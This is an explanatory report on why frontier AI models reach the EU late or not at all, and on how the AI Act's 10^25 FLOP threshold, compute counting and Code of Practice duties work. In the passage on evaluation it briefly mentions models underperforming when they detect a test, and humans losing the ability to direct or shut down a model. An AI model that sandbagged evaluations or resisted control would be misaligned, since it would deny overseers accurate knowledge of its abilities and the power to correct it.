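# Late and withheld releases of frontier AI models in the European Union, and the compute threshold for mandatory evaluation

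## How AI models are released, and what counts as late or withheld in the EU

On 8 July 2026, Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, an AI model for programming and office work. Customers in the United States could use it that day, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it was "not yet available in the EU". The Star's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* (2026) reported that the company expected to release it there in mid-July.

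Grok 4.5 is a frontier model, which means a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, uses "general-purpose" for a model that can perform a wide range of tasks and that firms can build into many products. A staggered release is one in which a developer releases a model in some countries before others, as SpaceXAI did. Developers do this through geo-restriction, which means refusing access based on location or domicile, either temporarily or permanently. A model counts as late in the EU if Europeans get it after Americans do, and as withheld if they do not get it at all. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, applied the same definitions to 375 releases in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, the largest study of the subject so far.

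Under trusted access, a developer releases a model only to organisations it has vetted, usually because the model could do serious harm if misused. GovAI gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber as examples. Most American banks cannot get such a model either, so a European bank's exclusion is not by itself evidence that European law is the cause. Vetting can still lead to differences in access between Europe and America, as a Euronews headline from September 2026 suggests: *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

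People often blame late releases on one rule in the AI Act. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it, and the developer must then evaluate the model and meet several other duties. Much of the evidence about which delays this threshold explains is in details that news reports tend to omit, starting with exactly what the developer released and how.

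### Four channels of release

The most familiar channel is the consumer app, a website or phone app in which a person types a question and the developer's servers run the model. Programmers mostly use an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the developer's servers and get the model's answer back for a fee that depends on the amount of text. On a cloud platform, Amazon, Microsoft or Google runs the model in its own data centres and sells similar access to companies that already keep their data there. In the fourth channel, the developer publishes the model's trained parameters, known as open weights, and anyone with enough hardware can download and run the model without further contact with the developer.

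A model can reach different channels on different dates for reasons unrelated to geography. Grok 4.5 was available on its first day in SpaceXAI's coding tool and developer console, and in the code editor Cursor. GitHub (2026) added it to Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, on 28 July and warned that the rollout would be gradual. A European who first encountered the model in Copilot that week might have blamed EU regulation for the delay, although American Copilot users had also waited.

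A model's release date in Europe can also depend on how people access it. GovAI found that Europeans got the web app for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus 71 days after Americans in 2024, but the API opened in both places at the same time. For part of that spring, European programmers could build products on what was then the highest-ranked model in the world, while Europeans who couldn't program had to wait for the web app.

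The split makes some legal sense. In a consumer app, the developer deals directly with individuals, stores their conversations and decides whether to train on them. An API customer is usually a business that decides what personal data to send and is responsible to its own users for that choice. Data protection law puts the heavier duties on whoever decides what the data are for, so the same model can carry more legal risk in an app than behind an API. Product reasons, such as support for more languages, could also hold back an app but not an API.

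Under the AI Act, a developer's duties begin when it places a model on the market, whatever the release channel. This means first making the model available in the EU in the course of business, whether paid or free. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) list ways this can happen, including through an API, a cloud service, a public download, a copy on a customer's own machines, a web chatbot or a mobile app. A model used only internally can also count if the company relies on it for processes that are essential to a service it provides to others. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission has said in its *General FAQ* on them that it will base enforcement on this reading.

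וReleasing a model through one channel in the EU is therefore enough to trigger the Act's obligations for that model. A developer that sells API access there but holds back the app already has those obligations, and delaying the app does not reduce them. A delay in only one channel thus suggests a cause other than the 10^25 threshold.

Since the Act took effect for these models, developers have also had to publish a summary of their training data, which can establish when a model was officially placed on the EU market. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Muse Spark gives that date as "4/8/26". This is 8 April in American order, though a European reader would take it for 4 August. The April date matches the publication date recorded in AIAL's *Muse Spark* (2026), an assessment of the summary by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin. On paper, the EU release was not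 delayed, but the date does not show which products Europeans could use that day.

### How a block works

A consumer app can check which country a user is in. Its server can infer the country from the IP address of the user's device, and the Apple and Google app stores list an app only in the countries its developer selects. Some services also ask for a local phone number or payment card at sign-up. None of these measures is fully reliable. For example, a virtual private network (VPN) can route a user's traffic through a computer in another country, so the server infers the wrong location.

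Developers limit API access more through contracts. The developer publishes a list of supported countries, the customer agrees to use the API only in those countries, and the billing address provides a rough check. Adding a country to the list can be enough to extend access there. Meta advertises the API for its Muse models as a public preview "with expanded global access".

These checks establish where users are tolerably well, but they are poor at establishing who users are. An IP address may show that a user is in California, but it does not show the user's nationality. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using certain Anthropic models. Anthropic cut off access to them for everyone, including Americans, because it had no narrower way to comply reliably, according to the AFP report *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (Digital Journal, 2026).

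On cloud platforms, the customer's location is easy to confuse with the location of the computer that answers the request. Amazon decides which models are available in each region, meaning a cluster of its data centres. For some models, customers can also have requests routed more widely, either within one geography, such as the United States, or worldwide. When Grok 4.6 reached Amazon's Bedrock service in August 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports SpaceXAI Grok 4.6 with Cross Region Inferencing* (2026) listed a US option and a global one. Neither is much use to a European firm that must keep its data inside the EU. Such a firm may be free to buy the model but unable to use it, even though no one has geo-restricted it.

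A developer that releases a model's weights openly can restrict their use in the EU only through the licence. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* grants no rights in the multimodal Llama 4 models (those that handle images as well as text) to individuals domiciled in the EU or to companies with their principal place of business there. People who use a product that contains such a model are exempt. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a company based outside the EU may build the model into a product and sell that product in the EU, and it may have staff in its EU office do the work. A company based in the EU may do neither. The restriction depends on where the company is based, and the location of the computer or the customer hardly matters.

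Nothing in the model files enforces such a clause. Once someone has copied the weights, they run as well in Warsaw as in Chicago, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes how hard developers find it to monitor any open-weight model after release. The clause does create legal risk, which a bank's lawyers will take into account even if a hobbyist ignores it. Developers can also leave such clauses out. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta released the open-weight model Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 in August 2026. That standard licence has no territorial limits.

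The wording of an exclusion can also determine who is responsible under the AI Act. Suppose a developer supplies a model to a customer outside the EU, and the customer builds it into a product and sells the product in the EU. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the developer is responsible for the model unless it has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including as part of other products. If it has, the customer is responsible. Meta's clause fits this test poorly, because Meta expressly allows foreign firms to bring Llama products into the EU. Meta wrote the clause before the guidelines existed, so the poor fit proves little about its motives, but a developer that mainly wanted to avoid the Act would have had reason to write a stricter clause.

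### Models and the features built on them

Some of the best-known European delays involve product features rather than models. In June 2026 Apple announced Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant, and said that iPhone and iPad users in the EU would not get it. Apple gave no timeline, as Stan (2026) reported in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*. The assistant runs on technology from Google, as a Commission spokesman pointed out (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*), and Google offers its Gemini models to Europeans through its own products. The feature Apple withheld was a particular way of connecting a model to the phone and the data on it.

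The AI Act makes a similar distinction between models and systems. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the law, describes models as essential components of AI systems but not as systems in themselves (*AI Act Documents*). Adding a user interface, for instance, turns a model into a system. The European Commission applies the same logic to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. In its view, an agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model and is a system because it has some form of interface.

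The 10^25 threshold applies to models. If a feature is missing in the EU but its underlying model is on sale there, the threshold is unlikely to be the cause. A more likely cause is something the feature adds, such as access to messages or control of the phone. The exception is when a company offers its own new model only within its own product, because releasing the product would then also place the model on the market.

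### Which Europe?

News reports often write "Europe" when they mean the EU, but the difference can be useful evidence of why a release was late or withheld, because the laws differ. The EU has 27 member states. The European Economic Area (EEA) adds Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which adopt much of EU law, but each new law applies to them only after a joint committee adds it to the EEA agreement. Switzerland is in neither and has its own data protection act. The United Kingdom left the EU in 2020 and has not adopted the AI Act, but it kept a version of the EU's data protection law under its own regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office.

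If a model is released in Britain on the first day but not in the EU, that suggests the cause is a rule that Britain lacks or that British regulators apply differently. If Britain, Norway and Switzerland are also excluded, data protection becomes a more likely cause. In 2024 Meta paused its plans to train AI on users' posts in both the EU and the UK, and said it would work with the British regulator before starting there, according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*. If everyone outside the United States loses access, European law is not a plausible cause. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that British users also lost access when Anthropic withdrew its models in June 2026.

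This clue is weaker than it looks because companies define regions in their own ways. In the terms for its virtual reality products, Meta (2023) includes Andorra, San Marino and the Isle of Man in the "European Region" along with the EU. The company's chatbot, Meta AI, launched in 41 European countries in the same week, as McKay reported in *Meta's AI Assistant Expands to 41 European Countries with Limited Capabilities*. At least 14 of those countries had also waited for it, although they were not in the EU. A company may find it simpler to treat Europe as one market than to run a separate launch for a non-EU country such as Norway.

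### The three laws that developers cite

Companies that explain a European delay mostly point to one of three laws. Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* lists these as the Digital Markets Act, the AI Act and the EU's data protection rules. The laws differ in what they regulate, who enforces them and when they began to apply.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018 and governs any use of personal data, including training a model on people's posts. National data protection authorities enforce it, and the Irish authority takes the lead for the many American companies with European headquarters in Dublin. Privacy regulators forced Meta to pause the European launch of Meta AI, which had been available in the United States since 2023, as reported in 9to5Mac's *Meta AI chatbot rolling out to Europe after privacy delay*.

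The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law for the largest platforms, called gatekeepers. The European Commission enforces it. It has applied since 2 May 2023, and the first gatekeepers had to comply from March 2024. Among other things, a gatekeeper such as Apple must give rivals access to its platform on equal terms, regardless of the size of any AI model involved. Apple blames this duty for the absence of Siri AI.

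The AI Act became law on 1 August 2024, but its duties for general-purpose models have applied only since 2 August 2025. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises compliance. It promised that for the first year it would work with developers who had signed a voluntary code and would not hold incomplete compliance against them; the power to enforce the duties with fines began on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission. For models on the market before August 2025, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

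No developer had to evaluate a model because of the 10^25 threshold in 2023 or 2024, when several of the longest delays occurred, although a cautious developer might have been preparing for a law it expected. GovAI's data end in May 2026, before enforcement. Grok 4.5 came out 25 days before the Commission could fine anyone under these rules.

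## How the EU counts training compute, and which models cross 10^25 operations

The 10^25 threshold can explain a late release only if the model is above it. Outsiders often cannot tell whether it is, because few developers publish how much computation they used. The amount of computation is also only one part of the legal test.

### The test in Article 51

Article 51 of the AI Act places a general-purpose model in the stricter tier, for models with systemic risk, if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to measure directly, the Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) has them, unless the developer shows otherwise. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers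 with decimals. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the provision as of 27 July 2026, still gives the 10^25 figure.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that high-impact capabilities are not a fixed level, and the Commission expects the bar to shift as models improve. But the threshold of 10^25 operations stays the same until the Commission changes it through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. Article 51 requires the Commission to do this when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art.

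A model can also match the most capable models while using less compute than the threshold. As worded, Article 51 still puts it in the stricter tier. But unless a delegated act adds other indicators, a developer that builds its own model has to notify the Commission only when the model crosses the compute threshold, so such a model could go unreported.

The Commission can deal with that case by designating a model itself, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act sets out the criteria. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* lists the first ones as the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the quality or size of the data set, and training compute. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* also mentions the number of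 users and access to tools, which have little to do with size. The Commission has since said that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the December 2023 political agreement, adds that the agreement presumed a high impact once a model was available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A fairly small model with many European customers could therefore be placed in the same tier as a frontier model.

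When the Commission designates a model on these grounds, the extra duties begin once the developer is informed. The developer can request a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. If the Commission upholds the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

### Notifying the Commission and contesting the presumption

Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Because developers plan large training runs and allocate chips in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main run starts, so a notification may be due well before training ends. The notification must give the compute to two significant figures and explain how it was estimated. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can fine it and designate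 the model, with duties backdated to when the model crossed the threshold.

The developer may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, so the obvious argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The developer has the burden of proof and should supply the model's scores on benchmarks (standardised tests of ability), or forecasts of those scores if training is unfinished. The Commission then considers whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, taking into account, among other things, how far the model exceeds the threshold.

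The Commission regards safeguards as a way of managing systemic risk, so a developer cannot use them to show that its model poses none. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers a challenge to the presumption. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can later designate the model under Annex XIII.

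*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* likens this procedure to the DMA's, under which a company can contest its status as a gatekeeper. It contrasts both with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which a company has to go to court to contest its status.

The right to contest is probably more useful now than when legislators wrote it. In 2023, a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations was close to the largest in the world. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated Grok-3's training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 operations, about 40 times as much. A developer just above the threshold can now point to that gap, but it still has to show that its model's capabilities lag too.

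### What goes into the count

The threshold applies to cumulative compute, which under Recital 111 of the Act includes the compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Pre-training is the long first phase, in which a model learns general patterns from a very large amount of text or other material. Fine-tuning is later training that adapts the model to particular tasks or ways of responding. Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has produced. As a general rule, the European Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

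The count includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, even if the developer discards some of that data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt, since a developer may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. A developer that builds on existing weights, or merges the weights of several models, must add the compute used to train them.

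The Commission does not count compute used for evaluations or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) toward the threshold. It also excludes failed experiments with synthetic data, research that improves a model only through what staff learn from it, and the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during training.

The most far-reaching exclusion may be for distillation, in which a developer uses a large "parent" model to teach a smaller one. The compute used to train the parent does not count towards the smaller model's total. Compute used to generate private training data with the parent does count, but it can be a small fraction of what was used to train the parent. A small model can therefore gain much of a frontier model's ability and stay below 10^25 operations.

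The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its main pre-training run, whatever the developer does to it afterwards. Compute therefore keeps adding up after release, and a model released below the threshold can cross it through further training. Two products from the same developer with different names can also legally be a single model if both come from the same pre-training run.

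### Two ways to estimate the total

Developers may use any estimation method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore report 9 × 10^24 operations in good faith when the true total was almost 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The guidelines describe two common methods.

One starts from the model's architecture. For a large language model of the standard "dense" kind, the approximate formula is:

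C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more, which gives the factor of six in the formula.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

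6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Epoch AI gives the same total, which is nearly four times the threshold. The model would have crossed the threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through training. The formula needs adjusting for "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so counting all of them would overstate the compute.

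The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U the utilisation, meaning the share of that peak the chips actually reach. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and 40% utilisation:

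10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations per second

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

That peak speed is close to the 989 trillion operations a second that the European Commission assumes for Nvidia's H100 chip in one of its examples. With 100,000 such chips, the same developer would reach the threshold in under three days. Many chips run faster with less precise numbers, but the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

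Outsiders can also use the hardware method, because they may know roughly how many chips a company used and for how long, even if the company hasn't published anything about the model's size. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's compute this way.

### The lower figure of 10^23, and firms that modify models

Only a general-purpose model can be classed as posing systemic risk. Under the Commission's indicative test, a model is general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 operations to train it, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold, and it can generate language, or images or video from text. For models outside the systemic-risk category, the Commission counts only the compute that directly updates the parameters, so compute used to generate synthetic data does not count.

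The Commission chose 10^23 operations as typical of a model with a billion parameters and a large amount of training data, but its own examples show that parameter count is a loose guide to compute. One model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below that figure, at 7.5 × 10^22, while another with 600 million exceeds it, at 1.3 × 10^23, because its developer used about eleven times as many tokens.

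A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations, and a versatile model can be general-purpose even if its training took fewer than 10^23. The Act itself sets the 10^25 presumption, while the 10^23 figure appears only in the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

Many European firms adapt other companies' models and could worry about becoming legally responsible for the result. Under the guidelines, a firm normally becomes the provider of a modified model, with duties of its own, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, enough to train it on another 5.2 trillion tokens. A firm that fine-tuned the model on 10 billion tokens of its own documents would use about 2.4 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the original compute.

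The Commission made the limit relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. If a firm neither knows nor can estimate the original model's compute, the limit becomes a third of the relevant threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model poses systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not.

A firm whose changes to a systemic-risk model exceed the limit must notify the European Commission and meet the stricter tier's duties. If its changes to any other general-purpose model exceed the limit, it has to document only those changes and the new training data, according to the Commission's FAQ. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently exceed the limit.

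### Where the figure came from

Compute entered the negotiations on the AI Act late. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, negotiators discussed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 operations before settling on 10^25. A prominent paper in July 2023 had given 10^26 as an example of a simple rule for identifying models that might be dangerous. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), citing a Euractiv report, recorded that 10^25 was in a compromise text by 7 December 2023. The negotiators reached political agreement the next day.

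The Commission explained the choice of threshold in a set of questions and answers reprinted in EuPC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The threshold covered the most advanced models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The Commission said these models' capabilities were not yet well enough understood. It called compute a "first proxy" for capability and said the threshold could go up or down. The threshold therefore roughly marked the frontier in late 2023, and nobody had identified a particular danger that begins at 10^25 operations.

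Some critics thought at the time that the threshold would catch too few models. On 9 December, the legal scholar Hacker (2023) called it too high and knew of only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and "perhaps one or two other models" above it. In early 2025, the European Commission still said that only "a handful of companies" made models with systemic risk, and estimated that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros.

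### How many models are above it

The most detailed public count is by Epoch AI, which lists 33 models at or above 10^25. It names another 22 that it thinks are probably below but cannot rule out. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025. These are some of its estimates:

| Model | Developer | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Mistral | 1.1 × 10^25 | Low precision |
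| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 1.6 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | High precision |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | 5.0 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| Grok-3 | xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision |

Press counts in spring 2026 were much less consistent. On 20 April, Tech Jacks Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* (2026) reported 12 models above the threshold. By 2 May, the same website reported more than 30 and warned compliance teams that the count had more than doubled in under two weeks (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026). It credited both figures to Epoch AI, but said it had no working link to a source and could not confirm the reason for the jump.

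New releases cannot explain the difference, because Epoch AI's list already had 33 models from mid-2025 or earlier. The higher figure fits that list, so it was probably about a year old when it was reported as news. The origin of the 12 is less clear. The 33 models come from 12 developers, so someone may have mistaken the number of developers for the number of models, but this is a guess.

Even the figure of 33 is uncertain. Epoch AI classes nine of its estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. When a developer has disclosed too little, Epoch AI often estimates compute from benchmark scores, because models with more training compute tend to score higher. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the method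 gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put the model above the threshold.

The number of models in the EU's stricter tier could also differ from Epoch AI's count for legal reasons. The duties apply only to models on the EU market, but Epoch AI counts models worldwide, including Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training. It also lists OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 separately, although it thinks o1 was probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o, the two would count as one model under the Commission's approach. Inflection-2, whose developer reported 1.0 × 10^25 operations, may not be over the threshold, since Article 51 requires more than 10^25.

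The total must be higher by now, because the list contains none of the models released since mid-2025. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) said that the threshold would catch many of the language models on the market, whereas Hacker had counted four at most in 2023. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by GovAI, forecasts a total of 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028.

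## What the AI Act requires above the threshold, and whether it can delay a release

A developer does not need official permission to release a model in the EU, however far the model is above the 10^25 threshold. The developer must tell the European Commission about the model, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report on the results, but it chooses the release date. The AI Act could still delay a release, because some of this work takes weeks and a developer that does it badly risks a large fine.

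The Act sets out the duties in a few paragraphs. Most of the practical detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can follow to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), applies only to models with systemic risk, while the transparency and copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models.

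### One model's path to the EU market

Suppose a developer that has signed the Code starts training a model on 4 January 2027. It knows that day that the model will cross the threshold, and it wants to release the model in the EU on 1 June. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. Its main deadlines, ignoring public holidays, would be:

| Step | Rule | Latest date |
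|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold | 18 January |
| Confirm a safety and security framework | Within four weeks of notifying, and at least two weeks before release | 15 February |
| Start the main evaluations | Before release; the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most | 4 May |
| Complete the documentation, copyright policy and training summary | By release | 1 June |
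| Give the AI Office the Model Report | By release | 1 June |
| Give the AI Office a late Model Report | Up to 15 business days after release, under certain conditions | 22 June |

The developer does not have to wait for a reply to its notification. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but a developer may sell a model before it is listed. Only the extension for a late report depends on the AI Office's judgement, and that extension is meant to let the developer release the model sooner.

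The framework is a company-wide document on how the developer assesses and reduces systemic risks. It must define tiers of capability, describe the safeguards each tier requires, and estimate when the company's models will first reach a new tier. An established developer already has a framework and must review it at least once a year. A newcomer must write one, though in this example it would be due three and a half months before the release.

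### Duties of every general-purpose model

Some of the work has nothing to do with the threshold. The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four duties for developers of general-purpose models:

- keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give firms that build products on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
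- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to recognise when rights holders have opted out of having their work used;
- publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

Developers who release open-weight models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. An open-weight developer that crosses the threshold therefore takes on that paperwork as well as the testing.

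A developer must produce the copyright policy and the summary whether its model was trained with 10^24 operations or 10^26. If its lawyers hold up a European release because they worry about what the summary will reveal to authors and publishers, the delay is due to the AI Act but not to the 10^25 threshold.

### Evaluation and the decision to release

*Article 55* requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing such as red-teaming. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a law firm summary, says that the developer must evaluate the model before first placing it on the market, and may use either its own staff or independent testers.

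The Code names four risks that developers must always examine. A model could help people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or large-scale cyberattacks. It could be used to manipulate large populations or powerful decision-makers. Humans could also lose the ability to direct it, change it or shut it down. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights.

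Suitable tests include sets of questions, practical tasks and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. A test can easily understate what a model can do. Testers may give the model poor instructions or too little computing time, its safeguards may make it refuse, or it may underperform because it has detected the test. The Code therefore requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. Testers must have access to the version with the fewest safeguards and must also test how well the safeguards withstand attack.

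The Code goes further than the law by requiring independent external evaluators as well as the developer's own team, with two exceptions. One applies when a developer has searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The developer can then release the model without external testing, but must account for the added uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

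The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one the developer has already assessed, or one that was on the market before the Code. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially increase the risk, and must not introduce any materially different risk scenario. This makes it easier to release a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model, but rarely helps with a new frontier model, which is marketed as more capable than the last one.

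After testing, the developer compares the results with the criteria in its own framework, adds a safety margin, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead. No official takes part in this decision. The framework must also state whether and how governments influence the decision, a requirement that would make little sense if every release needed government approval.

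The Code suggests as one safeguard that providers offer the API only to vetted users at first and widen access gradually. Trusted access can therefore be a way to comply with the Act.

### The Model Report

The Model Report contains the developer's case for releasing the model. It describes how the developer built the model, how it differs from the developer's other models and how it should behave, including the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. It must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, what could invalidate that reasoning and how the developer reached its decision.

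The report must also contain all evaluation results that matter for understanding the systemic risks, and a description of how the testers ran and scored each test. For each relevant evaluation, the developer adds at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs so the AI Office can judge the results itself. The report covers the safeguards and their limitations, any available reports from outside evaluators, and the developer's plans for the model over the next six months. The developer may redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it.

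The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the developer places the model on the market. The developer may take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable, so the extension gives the developer more time to write but hardly any more to test.

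The duty continues after release. For its most capable models, a developer normally has to send an updated report at least every six months. If it plans a change that undermines its original case for release, such as giving the model powerful new tools, it must repeat the full risk assessment and finish updating the report before making the change available. This requirement could therefore delay a European upgrade to a model already on sale.

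### Incident reporting and cybersecurity

Article 55's other two duties are less likely to delay a release. Most incident reporting happens after release, and the Code's deadlines depend on the harm. A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights law. It must send further information at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

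Developers must have cybersecurity measures in place well before release, because a thief could copy the model as soon as it exists. The Code requires protection against insiders and against outside groups comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Developers must encrypt the model's parameters, limit access to them and check the backgrounds of staff who have it. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of euros on a model has commercial reasons to do much of this anyway. The duty ends once the developer publishes the parameters, and it does not apply to a model less capable than one whose parameters are already public.

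### Who signed the Code

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 signatories of the full Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. No Chinese developer of leading open-weight models, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, is on the list.

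Meta has refused to sign any part of the Code and was still outside it in late July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). It has the same legal duties as other companies, but it proves compliance differently and the Commission looks more closely. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that under the Commission's guidelines, companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information and have to provide more detail.

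Signing does not settle the matter either. The Code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

### Whether any step amounts to approval

Some press coverage gives the impression that the European Commission now approves models before Europeans can use them. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reported that the Commission could demand to evaluate models "before regional release" and said American developers faced pre-release review by two governments.

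*Article 92* of the AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model only if the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The article does not require a developer to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, or to hold the model back while an evaluation is under way.

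The Act comes closest to an approval procedure in Article 55, which requires companies that do not adhere to the Code to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". A cautious lawyer at Meta might want that assessment before a launch, but the article sets no deadline for the Commission to finish it and does not forbid a release in the meantime.

The Commission can, however, block a release in an emergency. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect on 10 August 2026, allows it to order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". There must be an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act. The Next Web is therefore right that the Commission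 can keep a model off the market, but developers don't need the Commission's approval and can release a model unless it intervenes.

### The Commission's powers and the size of the fines

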